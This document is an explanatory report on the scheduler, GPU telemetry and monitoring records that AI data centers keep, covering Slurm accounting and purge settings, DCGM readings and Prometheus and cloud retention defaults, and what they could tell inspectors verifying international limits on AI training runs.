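# What training, scheduling and power records data centers routinely keep

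## What records does a data center produce, and who holds them?

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and the electricity supply, cooling and network connections they need. Data centers that train AI models contain many thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Software logs which chips each job used, sensors measure power and temperature, meters count electricity, and finance departments issue invoices. Operators use these records to find faults, plan capacity and bill customers, and delete them when they are no longer needed for those purposes. Although nobody designed the records as evidence, they matter to people who study how governments might check compliance with limits on AI training, because they describe what the computers were doing.

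### How a training run uses a data center

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could contribute to AI regulation, describes the hardware as nested units. A node is a single computer, usually a server in a rack, with its own processor, memory and storage and often several AI chips. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one task, and a data center is the facility that hosts one or more clusters.

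Training a model means fitting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a large body of data. A training run is one continuous effort to do this. A single chip would take far too long, so the developer's software splits the arithmetic across thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results over a fast internal network throughout the run.

A job scheduler, such as Slurm, is software that assigns chips to queued work and records who used what and when. One training run may span many scheduler jobs, because engineers stop it to change a setting or restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, after a server fails. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI facilities, cautions that a data center is not necessarily devoted to a single training run, since operators can run many workloads in parallel or divide a site among users.

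The example throughout is an imaginary run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days. It uses 21.6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whether busy or idle. Assuming eight GPUs per server, it occupies 1,250 servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" for thousands of AI chips working for multiple months, which includes the example run. The run is still modest compared with the capacity of the biggest sites in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one campus in Abilene, Texas, has computing power equal to about 1,019,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the example run used H100s, it would need about one per cent of that capacity and could easily go unnoticed in the campus's total electricity reading.

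### The layers of records

Every layer of the machinery leaves its own kind of trace, and different companies may hold them.

| Layer | Typical contents | Possible holders |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | User, chips allocated, start and end times | Whoever runs the cluster: developer or cloud provider |
| Chips and servers | Power, temperature, activity, faults | Cloud provider, developer |
| Building and grid | Electricity drawn, cooling, on-site generation | Building operator, electricity supplier |
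| Training software | Settings, loss curves, checkpoints | Developer, software vendor |
| Money and access | Invoices, purchases, cloud audit logs | Provider and customer |

Chips and servers produce automatic, time-stamped measurements called telemetry. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training a language model on 504 GPUs, describes a dashboard that displays power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and energy consumption for the whole cluster and for each node. Experiment-tracking software stores a training run's settings, output files and loss curves, which plot how the model's error changes during training. Audit logs list administrative and data-access actions on a system and who performed them.

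Cloud providers already collect much of this data. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They report that providers hold customer details, billing data (which hardware, for how many hours) and cluster-level readings such as power consumption and network traffic, and that some also collect the utilisation of individual chips. They list billing, marketing, maintenance, detecting fraud and abuse, and financial record keeping as the commercial and legal reasons for collecting it. Cloud services are typically designed so that providers cannot inspect or retain a customer's code, training data or run settings. A provider can therefore count the chips and hours a customer used, and perhaps infer from the pattern of activity that the customer was training something, but only the developer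 has records of what it trained.

Six interviews are limited evidence, and they are more than two years old. Frontier AI companies publish very little about what records they keep or for how long, so most of the documented detail comes from university clusters and the occasional data set released by a company.

### One holder or five

If the developer of the example run owned the building and the chips, generated its own electricity and wrote its own experiment tracker, it would hold every record in the table, and no outsider would have a copy of the technical ones. Colossus 2, in Memphis, comes fairly close to this. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI owns the chips and installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power the site quickly. Cleanview, which publishes profiles of data-center projects, describes this supply as "behind-the-meter", meaning that the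 power reaches the buildings without passing through a utility's meter. SpaceXAI does not hold quite every record, though, because Anthropic and Cursor also use the site and would have their own records of whatever they run on it.

If the same run took place in Abilene, four companies would hold its records. Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, and the local utility is AEP Texas, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a commercial directory. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* also names Crusoe as the operator. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. OpenAI would therefore hold the training settings and loss curves, Oracle the invoices and much of the chip telemetry, Crusoe the building's power and cooling data, and AEP Texas the readings of the power the campus drew from the grid. The contract between Oracle and OpenAI would determine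 who runs the scheduler.

A fifth company may hold records if the developer rents its experiment tracker. The law firm Davis Polk writes in *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases* that more than 30 builders of foundation models, including OpenAI and Meta, rely on the Weights & Biases tracker as their "system of record". That wording is promotional. A vendor that hosts the tracker has a copy of the training log, but a customer may instead run the software on its own machines, leaving the vendor with nothing to hand over.

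The companies that hold these records can change during a training run, so an inspector's list of holders might be out of date by the end of it. CoreWeave (2025), a cloud provider, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May of that year, so one company can now both rent out the chips and hold the training log. OpenAI agreed to buy neptune.ai, which makes another tracker. TechInformed reported that OpenAI was already using that tracker to monitor its training runs.

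When five companies hold the records, anyone who wants all of them must make five requests, possibly under different laws, and deal with five deletion schedules. But the split also allows what accountants call reconciliation, which is checking independent records of the same activity against one another. A single company holding all the records could make them agree, so the same check would be weaker.

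### What makes a record useful later

How useful a record is months later depends on what it measures, its resolution, how long it is kept, who can alter it, and whether it can be linked to other records.

Scheduler data show that somebody reserved chips, but not whether the chips were used. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) analyses a trace that Alibaba released from a fleet that grew to 155,410 GPUs. Of some 40 million labelled requests, 52.7 per cent never became ready to run, although the machines that received them had enough GPU capacity. Counting every request as completed work would therefore greatly overstate the total, though this percentage is a share of requests rather than of GPU-hours, and long training jobs may behave quite differently. Counting installed chips would also overstate use, because the requests in the trace add up to about 255 million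 GPU-hours, while the fleet could have supplied 588 million.

Power readings can also be incomplete. In the data from TX-Gaia, an AI cluster at MIT with 448 GPUs, the telemetry covers only GPUs assigned to a job. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that each unassigned GPU draws 40 watts, but the total still excludes ordinary processors and cooling. At Abilene, the utility's meter would miss any power the on-site gas plant generated. WTOP's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the plant has a capacity of 350 megawatts and that Oracle has described it as backup.

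Resolution is the interval between readings. TX-Gaia's telemetry has one reading per GPU every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, the example run would produce about 778 billion power readings, compared with 21.6 million hourly averages. The hourly averages would be enough to estimate total energy, but they would not show a ten-minute crash and restart or the fine-grained pattern of activity that helps distinguish training from other work. As data age, operators often replace fine readings with averages over longer intervals, which is called downsampling. Some systems store summaries and detailed records separately from the start. *ARGUS* (2026), a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, condenses the activity in each time window into a summary of a few kilobytes and stores the complete traces elsewhere, so either could be kept longer than the other.

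A record's retention period is how long its holder keeps it before deleting or overwriting it. Heim and colleagues found that providers retain records for as long as regulations or their own business needs require, so the period varies by type of record. Disk space does not always limit retention. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that second-by-second telemetry from a large academic cluster, once compressed, took up only 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, telemetry from the whole example run would fill 2 to 11 terabytes, though full traces of the ARGUS kind would need more. Each server in the study had more than 5 terabytes of local storage.

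Records can also be lost outside any deletion schedule, such as when a hosting service closes. After agreeing to its sale to OpenAI, Neptune planned to close its hosted service after a transition period ending March 4, 2026. Ultralytics' *Experiment Tracking with Neptune* advised users to migrate or export their data. Trainy, a competitor with an interest in alarming those users, warned that Neptune would delete the data of anyone who missed the deadline.

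Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to change the billing data on hardware and hours. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to falsify. A customer can change power and network readings without altering the record, by reshaping the workload that produces them, though this would probably reduce performance. These judgements all assume that the customer and the provider are separate parties. They provide little assurance where the developer is its own provider, because the party with a motive to change the billing data then also controls the system that stores them.

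Linking records requires a shared field, usually a job number, a machine name or a time. The Execution-Idle study matched each second of telemetry to a scheduler job by timestamp and GPU allocation. Timestamps sometimes need correcting first. At TX-Gaia, the GPU readings used US Eastern time and the scheduler used Coordinated Universal Time, so the two were four or five hours apart depending on the season. After the correction, the number of GPUs with telemetry equalled the number the scheduler had allocated in the median minute, and was at least 86 per cent of that number in 90 per cent of minutes. Other gaps come from missing data or deliberate privacy measures. *OmniPilot* (2026) draws on a Slurm system in which roughly 92 per cent of job records include usage statistics, and it stores users only as salted hashes, scrambled codes that distinguish users without naming them. The Execution-Idle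 study let users exclude their jobs from the data. Both privacy measures are reasonable for a research cluster, but they would hinder an inspector who wanted to know whose run it was.

### Why retention matters to a limit on training

If several states agree not to train models using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, each will want to check on the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement, and notes that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computing. Satellite images can show that a data center exists and roughly how large it is, but not what ran inside it last spring. To find that out, an inspector needs the host's cooperation and, unless monitoring equipment was already running at the time, records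 that somebody has kept.

A prohibited run is over in a few months, but the model it produced remains usable, so suspicion may well arise after the operator has switched the chips to other work. Suppose the operator of the 90-day example run deletes its telemetry and scheduler logs after 30 days. By the last day of the run, the logs from the first 60 days are gone, and a month later none remain. An inspector who arrives half a year after the run finds no logs from those 90 days. The inspector would also find none at a neighbouring site that had trained no model, if its operator followed the same deletion schedule, so missing logs do not help to tell a compliant operator from a non-compliant one.

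A retention duty is a legal obligation to keep specified records for a specified time. Under such a duty, an inspector can expect a compliant operator to have the logs. An operator who cannot produce them can no longer cite routine deletion and has to explain why they were lost, destroyed or never made. Heim and colleagues point to finance and telecommunications, where the law already requires companies to keep records for investigators. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty between states could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, even if no one had detected a forbidden run. Its drafters could treat a failure to keep the required records in the same way.

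## What does the job scheduler write down, and for how long?

A requirement to keep logs would probably start with the job scheduler, because its records come closest to a list of who used which chips and when. The scheduler Slurm is unusually easy to study because its manuals are public and administrators at universities and laboratories discuss their settings publicly. Depending on those settings, Slurm may keep a row for every job indefinitely, delete the rows after a year, or never write any.

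### From submission to accounting row

A user submits a Slurm job, usually as a short script of commands with a time limit and the number of servers and GPUs it needs. Slurm's central program, the controller, places the job in a queue. When enough servers are free, the controller assigns specific servers to the job, records the start time and runs the script. Each program that the script launches across the servers counts as a step, and Slurm can record every step separately. The job ends when the script finishes, the time limit expires, someone cancels it or a server fails. The controller then records the end time and final state, and releases the servers.

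When a job starts and again when it ends, the controller sends a message to an accounting program called SlurmDBD, which stores the details in an ordinary database. SlurmDBD can collect data from several clusters in one location, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a guide from SchedMD, the company that makes Slurm. A developer with clusters at several sites might therefore have all its job records in one place, where an inspector could obtain them with a single request and an administrator could delete them just as easily.

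If SlurmDBD stops responding, the controller queues the records until it returns, but starts dropping messages once the queue is full. A long outage would probably leave gaps in the records of everyone using the cluster at the time, so it would be a poor explanation if only one training run's rows were missing.

ManKier's online copy of the manual for *sacct*, the command that prints accounting data, lists about 120 fields. Most concern processor time, memory and disk traffic, but the fields below are more useful for reconstructing a training run.

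| Field | Contents | Recorded once accounting is on? |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account, Cluster | Who ran the job, under which account, on which cluster | Yes |
| NodeList, AllocNodes | Names and number of the allocated servers | Yes |
| AllocTRES | Quantities of each resource allocated | Yes, but GPUs only if an administrator adds them |
| Submit, Start, End | Times to the second | Yes |
| State, ExitCode, FailedNode | How the job ended, and which server's failure killed it | Yes |
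| JobName, SubmitLine, WorkDir | Job's name, the full submission command, the working directory | Yes |
| Job script and environment | The submitted commands and the user's environment variables | No, each needs its own setting |
| ConsumedEnergy | Joules used by the job | No, an administrator must choose a source of readings |

### What an administrator has to switch on

Slurm keeps no accounting records unless an administrator chooses where to store them. The storage setting is unset by default, according to Debian's copy of the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, *slurm.conf*. SchedMD's example configuration used to set it to "none" explicitly. Nielsen (2024), in *Please remove AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/none from configuration examples*, asked SchedMD to change this after it confused a new user, and SchedMD lists the request as fixed in version 24.11.4.

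An administrator can also set Slurm to enforce limits on users without recording their jobs, which SchedMD suggests for sites with little interest in utilisation. A university that divides a cluster among departments needs job records to see who used what, but a company whose cluster serves a single training team has less use for them. An inspector could not treat their absence at such a company as suspicious on its own.

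Slurm does not track GPUs by default, even with accounting on. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists the defaults as billing units, processors, energy, memory, servers, disk, memory pages and virtual memory. Administrators can add GPUs to this list. In the SchedMD support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, an administrator added them and restarted the controller. The accounting row for a job then listed one Nvidia RTX 3090 and 14 processor cores.

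Even if nobody had made the change on the example run's cluster, the run's rows would still list 1,250 servers. An inspector who knew that each server held eight GPUs could calculate that the run used 10,000 GPUs. This inference is safe for a job that takes whole servers, but not for small jobs that share them.

The GPU model also matters, because a new chip can do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one. An administrator can track each model separately, but if a job does not request a particular model, the accounting row may list a different one from the one the job used. Checking the list of server names against a hardware inventory would be a better way to identify the model.

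The scheduler also does not save job scripts by default. If an administrator turns this on, it saves the commands that started the job, which may include the name of the training program and the location of its settings. Otherwise an inspector has only the submission command, the job's name and its working directory.

Energy is on the standard list of tracked resources, but Slurm collects no energy readings by default, so the field contains nothing useful. An administrator can have Slurm take readings from, for example, the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that monitors the hardware. These readings cover the whole server, so they are accurate for a job only if it had the server to itself, as the example run would. Slurm can also save a detailed profile of a job's energy, network and disk activity over time, but SchedMD's *acct_gather.conf* gives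 the default as "None".

### The example run in the accounting database

The example run starts on March 2, 2026, on a Slurm cluster that tracks GPUs but not energy. The entries below cover its first two weeks and use invented values.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48211 | 48211 | 48377 |
| JobName | base-a | base-a | base-a2 |
| User / Account | rlee / research | rlee / research | rlee / research |
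| AllocNodes | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| GPUs in AllocTRES | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Submit | Mar 2, 08:40 | Mar 6, 21:00 | Mar 9, 11:10 |
| Start | Mar 2, 09:00 | Mar 6, 21:30 | Mar 9, 11:30 |
| End | Mar 6, 21:00 | Mar 9, 09:30 | Mar 16, 11:30 |
| State | NODE_FAIL | CANCELLED | TIMEOUT |
| FailedNode | gpu0417 | none | none |
| Restarts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A server fails after four and a half days, and Slurm puts the job back in the queue under the same number. The job restarts from a checkpoint half an hour later. On March 9 an engineer cancels it to change a setting, then submits a new job, which runs until it reaches a seven-day time limit. The three entries, one for each start, cover 336 hours on 10,000 GPUs, or 3.36 million GPU-hours, about 16 per cent of the whole run. If interruptions continued at the same rate, the whole run would produce about 19 such entries, each with separate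 entries for its steps.

No field identifies these entries as a single training run. An inspector would have to infer this from the user, the account, similar names, overlapping lists of servers and short gaps between jobs. The number of entries depends on how the developer handles failures. If the script relaunches the training program on the same servers after a crash, Slurm records the restart as a new step within the same job rather than as a new job.

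An inspector unfamiliar with the command could easily miss part of this history. A search for job 48211 by number returns only the most recent entry and omits the first, which records 1.08 million GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of the run. An additional option includes the earlier entry, and the restart count of 1 in the second entry is a clue that it exists. A search without a job number or dates covers only the period since midnight, and ordinary users see only their own jobs unless they ask for others. An inspector would therefore want either a copy of the database or a full export made in their presence.

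Routine repairs can also change the totals. A runaway job, in Slurm's terminology, is one that the database still lists as running although it is no longer on the cluster. SchedMD documents a repair command that sets the job's end time to the latest of its submit, eligible and start times, marks it as completed and recalculates usage. The latest of these is normally the start time, so a job that had run for days would end up with a recorded duration of zero. If this happened to the first entry above, the totals would lose 1.08 million GPU-hours even though nobody had tried to hide them.

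### When Slurm deletes its records

Once accounting is on, Slurm keeps everything until an administrator sets a limit. By default, it never purges jobs, steps, events or aggregate usage, according to ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*, a copy of the manual for SlurmDBD's configuration file in version 26.05. The manual's sample configuration file sets much shorter retention periods.

| Record | Default | Sample file | Archived when purged, in the sample |
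|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Never purged | 12 months | Yes |
| Job steps | Never purged | 1 month | No |
| Events, such as server downtime | Never purged | 1 month | Yes |
| Aggregate usage | Never purged | 24 months | No |
| Job scripts and environments | Same as jobs | Not set separately | Same as jobs |

The scheduler keeps job records for as long as the database lasts unless an administrator configures purging. The sample configuration deletes job records after a year and step records after a month. With those settings, the step records from the first weeks of the example run would be deleted before the run finished.

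Slurm measures a job's age from its end time, and the unit in the setting determines how often it purges old records. "12months" triggers a purge at the start of each month, and "365days" triggers one every day. The job in the third entry of the mock record ended on March 16, 2026. Under the monthly rule, its record would survive the purge on March 1, 2027, because the job would be less than 12 months old, and Slurm would remove it on April 1. An inspector with a fixed visit date could work out the same way which jobs should still be on record.

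Purging deletes rows from the database, but Slurm can copy them to a file first. This archiving is off by default for jobs, steps, events and usage. When it is on, Slurm writes files whose names include the cluster, the type of record and the dates covered, and an administrator can load them back into a database. The default directory for these files is /tmp, which many Linux systems empty at a restart or on a schedule. An administrator who turns archiving on but leaves the directory unchanged could therefore still lose the records. SlurmDBD can instead run an administrator's own script to move the records to permanent storage.

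Usage totals can be kept longer than the records of individual jobs. SlurmDBD adds up usage every hour, day and month for each combination of cluster, account and user, and a separate setting determines how long it keeps these totals. The sample configuration keeps them for 24 months, twice as long as the job records. An inspector who arrived 18 months after the example run would find no job records. If the cluster tracked GPUs, however, the inspector could still see that the user rlee, under the account "research", had used about 21.6 million GPU-hours in roughly three months, an average of 10,000 GPUs.

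The average would be the same for one job on 10,000 GPUs as for a thousand jobs on ten GPUs each, but a limit on the size of a training run would apply very differently to the two cases. The hourly totals might help distinguish them. Between 10:00 and 11:00 on March 9, while the engineer was changing the setting, the account used no GPUs. A thousand independent jobs would be unlikely to stop and resume together, so several such pauses would be good evidence of one large job, though not of what it was doing. An administrator can turn the totals off, and turning them back on later does not fill in the missing period.

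### What sites do in practice

Administrators often say how long they keep records when they ask SchedMD or other users for help. These remarks are less formal than a published policy but are first-hand.

Nielsen (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, wrote that the physics department at the Technical University of Denmark never purges job information and has accounting records for every job since the cluster's first day. Senator (2023), in *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed*, wrote on behalf of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that it needs to keep job accounting history indefinitely. Both wanted to delete job scripts much sooner. Los Alamos needed scripts only while support staff might have to answer questions about a job, typically two to four weeks and at most eight weeks. Nielsen gave seven days as an example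 of how long to keep them.

Other administrators keep less. Young (2024, *Manually initiating a DB purge*) had three years of job records, saw no need to track anything at that stage, and planned to keep only 12 months. The existing limit was 1,000 days, and Young intended to shorten it in steps so that the database would not have to delete two years of records at once. Young did not name the organisation that owned the cluster.

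Washington University in St. Louis deleted job records after 12 months and step, event and reservation records after one month, without archiving any of them. Huang (*not enough job data stored in slurm database*, 2023) discovered this only after looking for old jobs and finding none. All five limits in the university's file match the sample in the manual, so somebody may have copied them. SchedMD's support engineer blamed the purge settings and said the company could not recover the older jobs unless the university had another backup.

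That diagnosis does not entirely fit the details in the ticket. On January 9, 2023, Huang searched for jobs between January 9 and March 9, 2022. Those jobs would have been 10 to 12 months old, so a 12-month limit should not have removed them. Huang also said the problem affected usage reports, but the file set no limit on aggregate usage. Perhaps the cluster began recording jobs later than Huang supposed, or an earlier configuration had a shorter limit. The ticket was closed without an answer. Since the administrator and the software's developer could not fully account for a gap in a university cluster's records, an outside inspector should expect some gaps that are innocent but have no clear explanation.

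All the sites that named themselves do scientific research, and none is known for training frontier models. Their reasons for deleting records may not apply to a training cluster. A university cluster can run so many small jobs that its job database becomes slow and hard to upgrade. The example run's job entries, about 19 in all, would take up almost no space. The operator of a cluster that mostly ran jobs of that size could keep every row for decades using very little storage, so a short retention period there would need another explanation.

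### Scripts without jobs, and jobs without scripts

Until this year Slurm had no separate retention limit for job scripts, so a site that stored them kept them exactly as long as its job records. If a site kept job records indefinitely, its table of scripts would keep growing, and Nielsen had heard from other sites that this made some upgrades take many hours. The physics department had therefore planned not to store scripts at all. Los Alamos had resorted to editing the database directly at SchedMD's suggestion, although SchedMD staff told Nielsen they generally advise against this because it is easy to delete the wrong rows. The Los Alamos case confirms that a database administrator can remove records without using Slurm's purge settings.

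In Slurm version 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced on May 26, SchedMD added separate limits on how long scripts and environment variables are kept. Earlier copies of the manual, such as SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, do not mention these limits, so an inspector needs to know which version a cluster ran at the time. If an administrator leaves the new limits unset, scripts are still kept for as long as the job records.

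The change could hinder or help an inspector. A site can now delete its scripts, the part of the job record that best describes what the job ran, after a week and keep the rest. But some sites that stored no scripts may begin to. Nielsen wrote in the ticket that the department could now switch the feature on safely. *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, Nielsen's later message to other administrators, advises starting with a limit of 2,000 days and lowering it gradually. Sites that follow this advice would hold more than before for some time, although Nielsen guessed that most would not want scripts after a few weeks.

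The size of the script table is hardly a concern for a cluster devoted to large training runs. Stephen Kendall of SchedMD wrote in the same ticket that storage depends on the number of jobs and the length of their scripts, and that some sites may find it practical to keep the scripts for a long time. A rule that required sites to retain scripts only for large jobs would take very little storage.

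### Kubernetes and private schedulers

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs packaged software across many machines, is a common alternative to Slurm. It has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database, but it records what happens to each workload, such as a start or a failure, as an event. Kubernetes deletes these events after a short, adjustable period. It can also keep an audit log of the requests that people and programs make to its control interface, including who created which workload, but the operator has to define what the log records. This log is separate from the ones that cloud providers keep about their customers' accounts. Queues for large batch jobs usually come from add-ons, each with its own way of keeping history.

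An operator who wants a long job history from Kubernetes has to copy the data into other software, so records of year-old jobs may be missing only because nobody arranged to save them. On a Slurm cluster with accounting switched on, the same gap normally means that somebody limited how long records are kept or deleted them. An inspector should therefore interpret missing records differently on the two systems. A rule that only barred operators from deleting existing job records would help preserve job history on such a Slurm cluster but would do almost nothing on Kubernetes.

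Large AI companies' practices are harder to establish. SchedMD's support tickets have separate fields for sites belonging to CoreWeave, Google and Nvidia, which suggests that all three run Slurm on some clusters, but the fields don't show how long the companies keep job records. A company that writes its own scheduler need not publish a manual, and without one outsiders cannot work out even the defaults. Alibaba, a very large operator, kept request-level records long enough to publish a trace of them. But a data set prepared for researchers is weak evidence of what a company routinely keeps, and frontier developers may not resemble either Alibaba or a physics department.

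### What a scheduler row cannot show

A complete set of rows for the example run would show that one user had 10,000 GPUs for about 90 days, but not what the user ran on them. Users choose job names themselves, so "base-a" could be a language model, a weather simulation or a service answering customers' questions. A stored script narrows the possibilities, but it may do little more than start a program whose code and settings are in other files. The job's size and repeated restarts would suggest training but not prove it.

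The job scheduler's records don't include the number of arithmetic operations performed, although a limit on training would normally be set in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips running at 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate perform twice as many operations as they would at 20 per cent over the same period, but the recorded start times, end times and GPU counts would be identical. If an administrator adds GPUs to the list of tracked resources, Slurm also tracks GPU memory and activity, but a chip can be active all the time and still work far below its peak rate.

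Multiplying the recorded GPU-hours by the chip's peak rate gives an upper bound on the arithmetic the recorded jobs performed. If that bound is below the limit in an agreement, none of those jobs can have broken the limit. This bound is probably the most useful thing an inspector could get from scheduler data alone, because it requires no judgement about what the jobs were for.

The bound holds only if the records cover all the work. An administrator can log in to servers and start a program without submitting a job, and Slurm then writes no job row. If the administrator first marks the servers as unavailable to keep Slurm from sending them other jobs, the event records should include the downtime. An entry showing 1,250 servers out of service for 90 days would be hard to explain as maintenance, but under the sample configuration Slurm would purge it a month or two after the servers returned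 to service. Servers never added to Slurm would leave no event records either. An inspector would have to find work on those servers by looking for chips that drew power while the scheduler had no job for them.

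## What do the chips and servers report about themselves?

An inspector needs readings from the hardware to find chips that drew power while the scheduler had no job for them. Servers provide these readings in two ways. Software running under the server's operating system reads each GPU's power, temperature and activity. Separately, the baseboard management controller (BMC) reads the server's sensors itself and keeps working if the operating system crashes. Both provide current values on request, but a history exists only if a program regularly collected and stored the readings.

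### From the chip to a database

Nvidia supplies two tools for reading data from its GPUs. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) provides basic readings such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds more detailed activity counters. Nvidia's *Feature Overview* also lists health checks and job statistics among DCGM's features. A separate program, the collector, takes readings at a fixed interval and sends them to a time-series database, which stores each value with a time and labels such as the server's name.

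*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses DCGM readings to study Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. The table includes most of those readings, along with the current power draw.

| Reading | What it measures | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts the GPU is drawing now | Whether a program was loaded, and roughly how hard the chip was working |
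| Total energy | Energy used since the GPU's driver software was last reloaded | Consumption across a gap in the other readings |
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one routine was running on the chip | Whether the chip was in use |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix-arithmetic units were active | Roughly how much arithmetic the chip performed |
| Memory used | Amount of the GPU's own memory in use | Whether the chip held a large model or data set |
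| Link traffic | Data exchanged with other GPUs and with the rest of the server | Whether the chips were working together |

Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" measures the share of time that a chip is running any routine, not how close it comes to its peak arithmetic rate. One small routine running continuously can produce a reading of 100 per cent while the chip does very little arithmetic. Tensor activity is a much better guide for AI training, which consists mostly of matrix arithmetic.

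The energy reading is a running total, so an inspector can find the energy used during a gap in the readings by subtracting the last value before the gap from the first value after it. This works only if nobody reloaded the driver during the gap, since reloading resets the total to zero.

### What the collector leaves out

Few of these readings reach a database unless someone sets up the collection. On Google's cloud, customers have to configure the monitoring agent to receive DCGM data, according to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*. The DCGM plugin for LDMS, the collector that Perlmutter uses, collects only two readings unless an administrator lists more, according to OVIS-HPC's documentation. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains how to add tensor activity and memory traffic to the standard set in its Run:ai cluster software. A cluster could therefore have a long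 history of temperatures but no record of tensor activity, although every chip could have supplied it.

Collection intervals also vary widely. Nvidia's exporter, which makes DCGM readings available to monitoring systems, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*. Google's agent defaults to 60 seconds. Perlmutter's administrators chose 10 seconds, and users cannot change it. The academic cluster in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* recorded a reading every second for a research project. At the exporter's 30-second default, the example run would generate about 2.6 billion power readings.

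### How long the database keeps readings

Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, often stores readings from Nvidia's exporter. Prometheus' *Storage* guide gives a default retention period of 15 days, which applies if an administrator sets neither a time limit nor a size limit. Prometheus stores readings in blocks and deletes a block only when all of it has expired, so some readings can last up to about a day and a half longer under the default setting. An inspector who arrived on May 31, 2026, the day the example run would end, would find readings only from about May 16 onwards. By June 18, the database would have deleted everything from the run.

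An administrator can also set a maximum size, and Prometheus then deletes the oldest readings to stay below it. If both limits are set, whichever is reached first applies. A size limit makes the retention period hard to predict, because adding servers or collecting readings more often fills the space sooner.

Some operators keep even less than the default. Virtuozzo's *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics* describes a packaged product that keeps seven days of readings and warns that a longer period could fill the disk. In GitLab's *Shorten Prometheus Server retention to address storage issues*, a developer proposed cutting retention from 15 days to two because Prometheus kept running out of storage. Neither case involves a training cluster, but limited disk space is an ordinary reason to keep a short history. It would be a weaker reason on the example cluster, because 20 types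 of reading taken every 30 seconds would take up only 50 to 100 gigabytes for the entire run, at Prometheus' estimate of one to two bytes per reading.

Prometheus keeps its local data on a single machine without a second copy, so a disk failure can destroy the history. An operator who wants a longer or safer record can forward the readings to another storage system. An inspector who finds only 15 days of readings in Prometheus should ask whether the operator also stored them elsewhere.

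When an administrator deletes readings by command, Prometheus records the deletion in a separate file and does not erase the data immediately, so a copy of the disk made soon afterward might still contain them. Administrators can also import old readings from a file, for example when migrating from another monitoring system, so a reading dated March may have entered the database much later.

### Coarser readings with age

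Managed monitoring services, which cloud companies run for their customers, often keep readings for longer than Prometheus does by default but reduce their detail over time. According to AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, keeps readings taken more often than once a minute available at full resolution for three hours. It then combines them into one-minute values until they are 15 days old, five-minute values until they are 63 days old, and hourly values until they are 455 days old. An AWS support article confirms that CloudWatch then deletes them.

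Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring quotas and limits* describes a gentler schedule for its managed version of Prometheus, which keeps readings at their original interval for one week, at one-minute intervals for the next five weeks, and at ten-minute intervals after that. Google Cloud announced a default retention period of 24 months for Prometheus readings and for measurements that customers define. It deletes some other types of measurement after six weeks, so the age of the oldest available GPU reading depends partly on how the customer sent it.

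The table compares these defaults for GPU readings that a customer has arranged to collect. It includes Nvidia's own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence.

| Age of reading | Prometheus | AWS CloudWatch | Google's managed Prometheus | Nvidia Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Original interval | 1 minute | Original interval | Kept |
| 30 days | Deleted | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Kept |
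| 6 months | Deleted | 1 hour | 10 minutes | Kept |
| 18 months | Deleted | Deleted | 10 minutes | Deleted |

Downsampled data can include more than an hourly average. For each period, CloudWatch can also return the minimum, the maximum and the number of readings. If the example run crashed for ten minutes, the minimum power for that hour would be unusually low. An inspector could not tell from these figures how long the crash lasted or whether the run had crashed twice, but could compare the hour with the restart times in the scheduler's records. An unusually low number of readings would show that the collector had missed part of the hour.

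### A copy at Nvidia

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service could leave a copy of the telemetry outside the operator's premises. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs. The customer installs a small program (an agent) on each server and enrols it with the service. The agent streams readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Settings* page gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

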